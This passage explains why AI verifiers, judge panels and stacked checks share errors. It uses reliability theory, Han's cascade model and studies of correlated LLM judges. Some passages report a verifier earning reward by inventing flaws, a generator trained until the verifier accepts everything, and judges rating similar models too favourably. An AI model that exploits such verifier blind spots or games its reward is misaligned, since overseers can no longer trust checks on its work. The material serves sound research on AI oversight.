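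In both the theory and the invented example, the judge stays the same. A larger batch contains more extreme answers, and choosing the highest score picks the ones the judge overrates most.

### Training on a verifier's verdicts

Developers also use verifiers to train generators, rewarding answers the verifier accepts. Training changes how often a generator gives each answer, whereas a retry loop can only select from the answers the generator already gives.

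Suppose a model answers a certain type of question correctly 1% of the time. Another 5% of its answers are wrong in a way that the verifier always accepts, and the remaining 94% are wrong in ways that it always rejects. The false-accept rate is about 5%. Training then eliminates the rejected answers and keeps the ratio of correct to wrong answers among the accepted ones at 1 to 5. The model is now correct 17% of the time and wrong 83%, and the verifier accepts everything. The false-accept rate has risen to 100% even though the verifier hasn't changed. Accuracy has also risen 17-fold, so a developer could easily count the training as a success.

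The verifier's mistakes may not average out over the many answers compared in training, because its errors on answers to the same question can be correlated. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) examined about 25,000 groups of eight answers to math questions, scored by simple rule-based programs, and found that the verifier's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. By Kish's formula, which divides the group size *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1) times the correlation, eight such answers are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones.

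The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units attached, but 0.69 for those with square roots. Part of the correlation may reflect differences in question difficulty, which Xin did not try to separate out. Xin also did not train a model to see whether it would learn to exploit the errors. But if a verifier tends to make the same mistake on most answers in a group, averaging over the group will not remove that mistake.

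Shao and colleagues found a loophole in how they first trained their verifier. They had rewarded it for giving flawed proofs the same scores that experts gave, so it could earn the full reward while inventing flaws. They then trained a second verifier to check whether the flaws the first one reported were real and justified its score. With this check added to the reward, the first verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before and the average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the second verifier also measured that quality.

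Shao and colleagues also retrained the verifier as the generator improved, because better proofs had subtler errors. To label new proofs without experts, the system checked each proof many times and had the second verifier vote on every reported flaw. It gave each proof the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported, or full marks if no reported flaw was confirmed. It discarded unclear cases or sent them to people. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely. They report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

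Retraining can remove errors that some of the checks catch. But if a flaw gets past every check, this process labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

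## What happens when checks share errors

Running a verifier repeatedly averages out the randomness in its verdicts, but not its tendency to accept a particular wrong answer. If a verifier accepts a wrong answer 70% of the time, a majority vote over many runs will accept it almost every time. Requiring all of ten runs to accept the answer cuts that to about 3%, but a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 99% of the time still passes about 90% of the time.

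Huang and colleagues saw this difference when one model checked the same math proofs repeatedly. Majority voting barely changed how well the model judged the proofs, but rejecting a proof if any run found a flaw steadily improved the results.

How much repeating a check helps therefore depends on how the verifier's tendency to miss an error varies from one error to another. Software engineers worked out much of the theory in the 1980s.

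### Hard inputs make separate programs fail together

Designers of critical software, such as flight controls, can have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and take the majority output, in the hope that the versions will fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such versions will usually fail together more often than if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

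Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a particular input. Two separate teams both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all the inputs the system receives gives

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, only the first term on the right would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is unlikely for any real task.

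Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that are always flipped under the same condition. Each has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time (the average of 16% and 36%), compared with 25% if the coins were independent.

The gap is much larger when failures are rare and fall on a few inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented cases, 99% of inputs cause no failures, and the hardest inputs cause 10% of programs to fail. A single version fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on about four inputs in 100 million. Because their failures fall on the same few inputs, both fail on about six in a million, roughly 145 times as often. A majority vote needs 17 versions to get its failure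 rate below one in a billion, instead of the five it would need if failures were independent.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that use different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) explains that the covariance between the two methods' difficulties then replaces the variance. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

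The same equations apply to repeated checks of a single piece of work. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses data from students who looked for 16 planted faults in two railway-signaling programs, 27 by reading the code and 36 by running tests. The code readers missed 43% of the faults on average, but the miss rate for individual faults ranged from zero to 81%.

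| Checks applied | Faults missed if checks were independent | Faults missed given the varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readings | 18.1% | 24.4% |
| Two rounds of testing | 23.3% | 30.6% |
| One of each | 20.6% | 18.9% |

The researchers calculated the last column from the miss rates for each fault, not by pairing students. Reading and testing together did better than independence predicts because testers often found the faults that readers missed. This gain over independence came entirely from one of the two programs. In the other, the covariance between the miss rates was slightly positive.

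Sorting the faults into types did not eliminate the underestimate. Using average miss rates for two types of fault, Littlewood and colleagues estimated that two code readings would both miss 20.7% of faults, still well below 24.4%, because difficulty also varied within each type. An operator who measures a verifier's miss rate separately for arithmetic and logical errors will probably underestimate shared misses in the same way.

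Difficulty also varies for current AI models. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The forecast average error rate per step, 4.9%, was almost exactly right, but the actual error rate varied sharply from step to step. An accurate forecast of the average is therefore not evidence that errors are independent.

Two AI verifiers built by different companies from different data can still miss the same errors if those errors are hard for both to notice.

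### Errors that survive several gates

Aksu's Odds Law assumes conditionally independent gates and leaves open the case where gates are partly correlated. Han (2026) models that case in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* by giving each wrong answer its own false-accept probability α. Once α is fixed, the gates decide independently. This model describes repeated runs of one judge well.

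In an invented example, half of all errors are easy to catch, with α = 0.1, and half are hard, with α = 0.5. The average is 0.3. Of 1,000 errors:

1. The first gate accepts 50 easy errors and 250 hard ones, or 30% of the total.
2. The second gate accepts 5 easy errors and 125 hard ones, or 43% of those that reach it.
3. The third gate accepts about 63 errors, nearly all of them hard, or 48% of those that reach it.

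If the gates were independent, 90 errors would remain after the second gate and 27 after the third. The later gates are as good as the first, but the errors that reach them are harder to catch. This does not happen when a cell rechecks a single kind of wrong molecule.

In general, an error passes *k* gates with probability α^*k*. The share of all errors that pass is the average of α^*k*, which statisticians call the *k*-th moment and Han writes as *m*ₖ. Suppose that a share *p* of the generator's answers is correct and that the gates accept every correct answer. The precision after *k* gates is then

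*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*ₖ)

If α is the same for every error, this matches the Odds Law. If α varies at all, *m*ₖ is larger than the *k*th power of the average α, so the law overstates precision from the second gate onward.

Han measures how much α varies by the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer:

correlation = variance of α / (average α × (1 − average α))

The correlation is zero if every error is equally likely to pass, and one if each error either always passes or never does.

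Han's main example has a generator that is right half the time, an average α of 0.3 and an assumed correlation of 0.3. The average α is realistic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, cites one AI verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on the MATH-500 benchmark.

Han also assumes that α follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With these values, a gate accepts a fraction (0.7 + *j*) / (2.33 + *j*) of the errors that reach it, where *j* is the number of gates those errors have already passed.

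| Gates | Precision if independent | Precision in Han's model | Errors reaching the last gate that it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

The two models give the same result for the first gate, so testing a single gate cannot distinguish them. The independence formula underestimates the share of wrong releases by a factor of about 20 after five gates and about 3,000 after ten.

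### Why each improvement takes more gates

If the gates err independently, each tenfold reduction in errors takes about two more gates, but in Han's example, each tenfold reduction takes about four times as many gates as the previous one.

| Target share of wrong releases | Gates needed if independent | Gates needed in Han's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 6 | 65 |
| 0.01% | 8 | 266 |
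| One in a million | 12 | about 4,500 |

This is polynomial decline, in which the error rate shrinks as a power of the number of gates. It happens because adding gates removes errors more slowly when their α is closer to 1. An error with α = 0.9 passes ten gates 35% of the time but almost never passes 100. An error with α = 0.99 passes ten gates 90% of the time and 100 gates 37% of the time. A stack of *k* gates therefore removes most errors whose α is well below 1 − 1/*k*, and most of the remaining errors have an α above 1 − 1/*k*. In Han's example, the share of errors with α within 1/*k* of 1 shrinks roughly as *k* to the power −1.63, and the share of wrong releases shrinks at the same rate.

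The exponent depends on how common nearly undetectable errors are. If no error had an α above 0.6, every gate would remove at least 40% of the errors that reached it, and the decline would be exponential instead.

Correlation also changes how many gates are worth running. If a correct release is worth 1,000 times as much as the computation for one gate, the best number of gates is six if they are independent and 15 in Han's example. If a correct release is worth a million times as much, the best numbers are 12 and about 220. An operator who assumes independence would stop far too early, although a different kind of check might then be a better use of the computation than 200 more runs of the same one.

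### The ceiling set by blind spots

Some errors may pass every time, like the perfect mimics that no amount of molecular proofreading removes. If a share *w* of errors always passes, *m*ₖ can never fall below *w*, so precision can never exceed

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *w*)

Suppose the generator gives 500 correct answers and 500 wrong ones, and 10% of the wrong ones always pass. Even if the gates release every correct answer and stop every other error, 50 of the 550 released answers are wrong, so precision cannot exceed 91%. More generally, if a fraction *w* of wrong answers always passes, the gates can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/*w*, which is 10 here, no matter how many gates there are.

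Precision can get close to the ceiling within a few gates. If the other 90% of errors each have a 22% chance of passing a gate, the average α is again 0.3. Precision is then 90.1% with three gates and 90.9% with five, and more gates add almost nothing.

A better generator raises the ceiling. If it is right 90% of the time and a tenth of its errors still always pass, the ceiling is 98.9%. But stronger generators tend to make errors that are harder to detect, so that share may grow. If it reached 30%, the ceiling would be 96.8%.

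Adding a gate that catches part of the blind spot also raises the ceiling. If it stops half of those errors, the ceiling rises from 91% to 95%. Han recommends this over adding more gates of the same kind. However, the model uses the same α for every gate on a given error, so it only approximates a mixed stack. A full treatment would use a separate α for each verifier on each error, as Littlewood and Miller did for programs.

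### When more gates lower precision

So far, the gates have accepted every correct answer. Real verifiers also reject some correct answers, such as valid code in an unusual style. Han therefore gives each correct answer its own true-accept probability β. If *M*ₖ is the average of β^*k*, the odds that a released answer is correct are

(*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*M*ₖ / *m*ₖ)

Another gate helps only if it accepts a larger share of the remaining correct answers than of the remaining wrong ones. A verifier can meet this condition at the first gate but not at a later one.

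In Han's example, α varies as before and β varies around an average of 67%. The first gate accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The wrong answers that reach the sixth gate are so hard to detect that it accepts 77.7% of them, compared with 76.5% of the correct ones. Precision therefore peaks at 78.7% with five gates and falls to 62.3% with 20. From 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, five gates release about 91 correct and 25 wrong, while 20 gates release about five correct and three wrong.

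The fall depends on how false rejections are spread across correct answers. The three right-hand columns of this table all use Han's distribution of α and the same average β.

| Gates | If independent | β varies as in Han's example | β is 67% for every correct answer | A third never pass, two thirds always pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 77.6% | 75.7% | 87.5% |
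| 5 | 98.2% | 78.7% | 72.8% | 93.1% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 75.1% | 48.7% | 97.3% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 62.3% | 4.5% | 99.1% |

A large stack needs plenty of correct answers that almost always pass each gate. If every correct answer faces the same risk of rejection at each gate, the stack eventually rejects nearly all of them, while some hard-to-detect errors survive. If false rejections always fall on the same answers, the first gate rejects those answers and later gates reject no more correct ones.

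Some real verifiers are closer to the last column. *VerifierBench* (2026) evaluates checking programs that language models write for AI agents' tasks. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every test case on their task, good and bad. Such a program releases nothing, so the system can complete fewer tasks, but the precision of its releases doesn't fall.

### False rejections when the system retries

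Han remarks that if a system retries until an answer passes, false rejections reduce throughput but not precision. Han's formula contradicts this, because *M*ₖ affects the odds that each released answer is correct. The formulas in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* also imply that false rejections affect precision when attempts are independent.

If a generator is right half the time and its one gate accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones (α = 0.3), each attempt has a 50% chance of releasing a correct answer and a 15% chance of releasing a wrong one, so precision with retries is 77%. If the gate accepts only two thirds of correct answers, the chance of releasing a correct answer falls to 33%, the chance of releasing a wrong one stays at 15%, and precision falls to 69%.

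Rejecting a correct answer does not directly release a wrong one, but it gives the generator another chance to produce a wrong answer that passes. Han's remark holds if the gates never accept a wrong answer or if the generator always answers the question correctly.

Retrying doesn't prevent the decline in Han's example either. If every attempt is a fresh draw, going from five gates to twenty raises the number of attempts per release from about nine to about 119, and the result still falls from 78.7% to 62.3%.

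The damage can be greater if false rejections depend on the question. Suppose that the false acceptance rate α is 0.1 for every question, but the gate accepts every correct answer to half of the questions and only 10% of correct answers to the other half. With a generator that is right half the time, a single attempt at each question gives a precision of 85%. With unlimited retries, precision is 91% on the first half of the questions and 50% on the second, for an average of 70%. Precision falls because most retries go to the questions where the gate works badly.

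### Measuring shared errors

Operators can estimate the correlation from a verifier's verdicts. In Han's procedure, they collect wrong answers from the generator, run the verifier on each one several times with random sampling enabled, and count how often it accepts.

Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation. Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of 1,000 wrong answers on each run and accepts 153 of them both times. If the verdicts were independent, it would accept about 90 both times. The variance of α is 0.153 − 0.3², or 0.063, and dividing that by 0.3 × 0.7 gives a correlation of 0.3.

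The errors used to test a verifier should come from the generator it will check. Errors that people plant, or that another model makes, may be easier or harder to notice. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests for one cause of this in medical questions about images. Six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers without knowing which model wrote them. This separates a verifier that is lenient toward every model's mistakes from one that is especially lenient toward its own.

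Two verdicts do not determine how a larger stack will perform. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) makes this point about voting, where quite different patterns of difficulty can produce the same results on pairs of calls. The same is true of gates. With an average α of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3, these are the extreme cases when half of the answers start out correct and the gates accept all of those:

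| Pattern of errors | Precision, 5 gates | Precision, 10 gates |
|---|---|---|
| 41% never pass, the rest pass a gate 51% of the time | 98.0% | 99.93% |
| 11% always pass, the rest pass a gate 21% of the time | 89.7% | 89.8% |

Han's 98.2% for ten gates lies between these extremes because Han assumes a beta distribution. We can only tell which pattern is closer to the truth by collecting more verdicts on each error.

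Estimating the ceiling is hardest, as Han shows with two simulated sets of 4,000 errors. In one set, 10% of errors always pass, so the ceiling is 91%. In the other, the same 10% pass 97% of the time, so the ceiling is 100%. With five verdicts per error, all 400 errors in the first group pass every time, compared with about 343 in the second. Other errors also sometimes pass all five times, which makes the two sets nearly impossible to tell apart. With 50 verdicts per error, all 400 in the first group still pass every time, but only about 87 in the second do, and Han's method correctly estimates a blind spot of 10% in the first set and none in the second.

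Even 50 verdicts could not distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 99.9% of the time. This is a problem when an operator extrapolates to more gates than the data cover. It matters less for small stacks, because an operator who plans to use five gates can run the verifier five times on each known error and count how many errors pass all five times, without assuming any distribution.

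Han tested the extrapolation on simulated verdicts. A model fitted to eight verdicts per error predicted a precision of 95.4% for five gates, when the true value was 95.3%, and its predictions stayed close to the true values up to 25 gates. The simulation followed the model's own assumptions, so it shows that the estimation works but doesn't show that real verifiers behave this way. Han was still working on measurements with real verifiers, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no published test of the full curve on real verdicts.

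The proof-checking results of Huang and colleagues allow a rough test of whether checks err independently. GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of correct proofs in a single check, so only 38% would pass 12 independent checks. The team's score was the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Accepting only 38% of correct proofs would have kept the score below 0.56, but it rose from 0.78 with one check to 0.87 with 12, which is possible only if at least 77% of correct proofs passed all 12.

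The false rejections therefore fell largely on the same proofs, probably in part because the human graders had missed real errors in some of them. The scores constrain the rate of false accepts much less. They imply that the 12 checks missed at most about 18% of flawed proofs, compared with about 32% for one check, and both independence and Han's model are consistent with that range.

### How many tests a very low error rate needs

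The most direct way to find a stack's false-accept rate is to test the whole stack on known errors. If the true rate is *q*, the chance that the stack catches all of *n* different errors is (1 − *q*)^*n*. This falls below 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*, so catching about 3/*q* errors without a miss supports a rate below *q* with 95% confidence.

| False-accept rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure |
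|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

A single failure raises the number of tests required by more than half, to about 4.7/*q*. Each test also needs a different wrong output. If a generator is wrong 1% of the time, collecting 2,995 natural errors means determining whether each of about 300,000 outputs is correct. Harmful actions by AI agents may be much rarer, so testers will usually have to create examples, and the result then applies only to errors like those.

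To estimate a verifier's average false-accept rate, testing it on new errors is much better than rerunning it on the same ones. Running it 30 times on each of 100 errors gives 3,000 verdicts, but if verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3, Kish's formula implies that they are only as informative as about 309 independent verdicts. If a blind spot covers 1% of errors, there is also a 37% chance that none of the 100 falls in it.

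Testing each gate separately and multiplying the results is valid only if the gates' errors are independent. In that case, three gates that each stop 299 test errors would support a joint rate of one in a million after 897 tests instead of three million. Suppose instead that all three gates miss the same 0.5% of errors. A shared set of 299 test errors has a 22% chance of containing none of these, in which case every gate would stop all 299. The stack's true false-accept rate would still be 0.5%, 5,000 times the claimed rate.

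## How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Han's model depends on the correlation between verifiers' errors, which has to be measured. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli measured it in May 2026 for nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Other researchers had collected 100 human answers for every pair, and Kohli counted the most common human answer as correct. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of pairs. Kohli then repeated the test on 1,000 items from each of three other datasets. SNLI also consists of sentence pairs, while judges chose between two explanations in AlphaNLI and between two AI responses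 in RewardBench.

| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes (Kish formula) | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own pattern of errors but voted independently. In the main test, the real panel scored 22 percentage points below the simulated panel and did no better than its own best single judge.

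All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs (5.1%), though fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. They agreed unanimously on 319 pairs, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. A typical judge's answer had odds of about 2 to 1 of being right, and these rose only to 10 to 1 when all eight others agreed. The eight extra judges together therefore improved the odds only as much as a single gate with a likelihood ratio of about 5.

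Kohli tried several ways to reduce the overlap in the judges' errors. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates that an algorithm estimated from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the prediction for independent judges on any dataset. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

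### Doubts about the labels

Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most. The majority answer on such a pair may be only the more popular of two reasonable readings. If all nine judges read "contradiction" more broadly than most people do, the study counts nine errors. This probably happened to some extent, since wrong verdicts of "contradiction" made up 51% of the mistakes on pairs that every judge got wrong.

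Ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation, though. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes by the Kish formula. The judges' errors overlapped even more on RewardBench, which has definite right answers.

Kohli also reports that shared difficulty accounts for only 7% of the gap in the main test, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown. But the study measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. Eckhardt and Lee's theory is about how hard an item is for the checkers themselves, and a pair that people find easy may be hard for every model. The result therefore rules out human disagreement as the main cause, but not difficulty for the checkers.

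The judges were also older models. By June 2026, other researchers were already testing GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeded several of them. The figure of about two votes applies to this panel on these tasks, and a panel of newer models could do better or worse.

### What the Kish formula counts

The statistician Leslie Kish devised the formula for surveys, where people from the same neighborhood tend to give similar answers. If *n* judges err independently, averaging their errors divides the variance by *n*. If the errors have an average correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be with independent errors. Kish's formula divides *n* by that factor to give the number of independent judges with the same variance. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. As *n* grows, the result approaches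 1/*r*, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent judges.

The formula requires every pair of judges to be equally correlated, but the correlations between Kohli's pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli therefore repeated the calculation with a method that doesn't require this (dividing *n* by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix) and got 2.16.

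A more serious limit is that the variance of an average does not determine how often a majority is wrong, or how often everyone is. In this invented example, three judges each assess 100 items:

| | Errors overlap in pairs | Errors overlap all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Items each judge gets wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Items any two given judges both get wrong | 8 | 8 |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.25 |
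| Effective votes (Kish formula) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Items all three get wrong | 0 | 8 |
| Items a majority gets wrong | 24 | 8 |

If all the items are wrong outputs, a stack that accepts an output only when every judge accepts it misses none in the first case and 8% in the second. A majority vote misses three times as many in the first case as in the second. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) shows more generally that the error rates and pairwise correlations of three or more models do not determine how often all the models fail together.

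Predicting joint failure requires an assumption about how difficulty varies, such as Han's assumption that it follows a beta distribution. Kohli's results allow a rough test of this. A beta distribution with the panel's average error rate of 32.5% and its correlation of 0.391 predicts that all nine judges will be wrong on 4.7% of pairs and right on 28.8%. The actual figures were 5.1% and 29.0%. This is a good match for a model with no other parameters to adjust, but the test used only one dataset, and the judges were classifying sentences rather than accepting or rejecting another system's work.

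### When every model fails

In June 2026, Chen counted how often 67 AI models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model with a single common factor, fitted to the average pairwise correlation, predicted 2.1%. A version that used the separate correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. The gap between the first prediction and the observed rate grew with the number of AI models, from none with two to a factor of about 2.5 with all 67.

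Chen concludes that every model fails on some of the same problems, and that pairwise correlations can't show this. Grading errors could produce the same pattern. The best model scored only 83.6% on the study's problems, although leading models had passed 95% on MATH-500 by early 2025, so the automatic grader may have rejected some correct answers. If it rejected an unusual way of writing the right answer, it would have marked every model wrong on that problem.

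How often models fail together also depends on the question format. When Chen gave 52 models 130 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, there was no question that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to 79 of these questions, there were ten (12.7%) that every model got wrong. Multiple choice hides joint failure because, in a large group, at least one model will usually pick the right option by luck. But a panel of five AI judges graded the written answers, and an error shared by the judges would also look like a joint failure. The earlier *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 models all failed on 160 of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, or about 1.3%.

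Lucky guesses help less in a series of gates than in a pool of answers, because a gate that rejects at random blocks the same share of correct outputs as wrong ones.

### Panels that beat their best member, and panels that don't

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used AI judges at Amazon to check product data in four languages. Each judge read a product description and a claim about the product, such as its color, and marked the claim as correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. The 21 judges were seven models with three prompts each. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. The average correlation was 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes by the Kish formula.

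This panel beat its best member by about three points. The comparison with Kohli's panel, and with a vote among 15 models on legal questions, shows that all three panels beat their average member:

| Study | Voters | Average voter | Majority vote | Best voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main test | 9 | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | 88.0% | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Legal questions | 15 | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |

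Whether a panel also beats its best member depends on how much more accurate that member is than the others, and the Kish formula does not include that gap. An operator needs reliable labels to find out which judge is best. Without them, a majority vote is a reasonable way to avoid choosing a bad judge.

Amazon's result is partly circular. The team had generated the data with known labels, and it accepted a label without review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it. This happened for 88.9% of products, and the panel was right by definition on all of them. Experts then audited 400 of these labels and overturned 12, so the team estimates that about 2% of all the released labels are wrong. The best judge still trails the panel by three points if it made the same mistakes on the mislabeled products, but it was about one point better than the panel if it was right on all of them.

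As a gate, the panel accepted 98.5% of the claims labeled correct and 3.5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 28. Because the labels are circular, this ratio is too high by an unknown amount. The 21 verdicts cost about two cents per product.

Varying the models helped more than varying the prompts. Three different models with one prompt each reached 91.8% on average, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%.

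*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but each question had four options, and at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group collectively knows the answers. Some of the five questions that every model missed were also poor tests, since one depended on a document that the models did not have and another was ambiguous.

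### Checking one's own work

Many systems use the same model to generate and verify answers, which raises the risk of shared errors. A model that answers again repeats most of its errors. Chen measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model, compared with 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. By the Kish formula, three answers are worth 1.2 independent votes in the first case and 1.6 in the second. Three votes from different models were also more accurate than three from the same model, by 2.7 points on average, though the 2.0-point advantage on MATH-500 was too small to rule out chance.

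A model may also fail to correct errors in its own text that it can correct in a user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error either into a user's message or into the model's own unfinished reply, and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The errors ranged from wrong sums to flawed steps in longer math solutions. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as the proportional drop in success when the error appears in the model's own reply. This drop averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning. At that average, a model that recovered from 60% of users' errors would recover from about 21% of the same errors in its own text.

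Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models often had the knowledge needed to correct it. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and fixing it. Training one model on about 5,300 examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, so this weakness probably matters less for newer systems.

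The obvious remedy is to show the model its output in a new conversation, as if someone else had written it. Tests that use inserted errors make this look more effective than it is. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own work, and showed them to the same models as a user's errors. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This test is stricter than a gate, because the model had to find the right answer and not just notice that something was wrong. The result still suggests that most of a model's natural errors would remain even if they were presented as someone else's.

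### Better generators make errors that are harder to catch

The false-accept rate also depends on which model made the error. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to math, knowledge and reasoning questions. On the math problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its likelihood ratio would be only 1.2, so the check would be almost worthless.

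The two generators come from different companies, and the verifier comes from the same company as one of them, which could explain part of this drop. But nearly every verifier did worse as generators improved, and Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong. They found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Iyengar's results on code are consistent with this.

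Using a stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard math problems, the average of the true-accept and true-reject rates leveled off at about 65%, where coin flips would give 50%. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they failed when they could not solve it. On the hard problems, 39% of false rejections followed a mistake in the verifier's own solution. Verifiers that fail to solve the same problems can therefore also make the same mistakes when checking answers to them.

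A verifier can narrow the accuracy gap between a stronger and a weaker generator. On a set of fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. But all these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the effect may be larger or smaller with current ones.

### Whether errors converge as models improve

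Two studies from 2025 found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so the team measured similarity by subtracting the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy, then dividing the result by the largest possible excess. The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. Similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

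Goel and colleagues also tested nine models as judges and found that they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B as correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67%. Yet the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard with four options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but agreement also varied with accuracy after controlling for company. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known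 connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this trend could come from mistakes in the answer keys. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and that two models' real errors are independent. If each model picks the true answer 60% of the time, they will agree on about 36% of the questions that both got wrong according to the key. If each picks the true answer 95% of the time, they will agree on about 89%, because most of their shared apparent errors are correct answers that the key marks wrong. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, but this doesn't rule out faulty keys.

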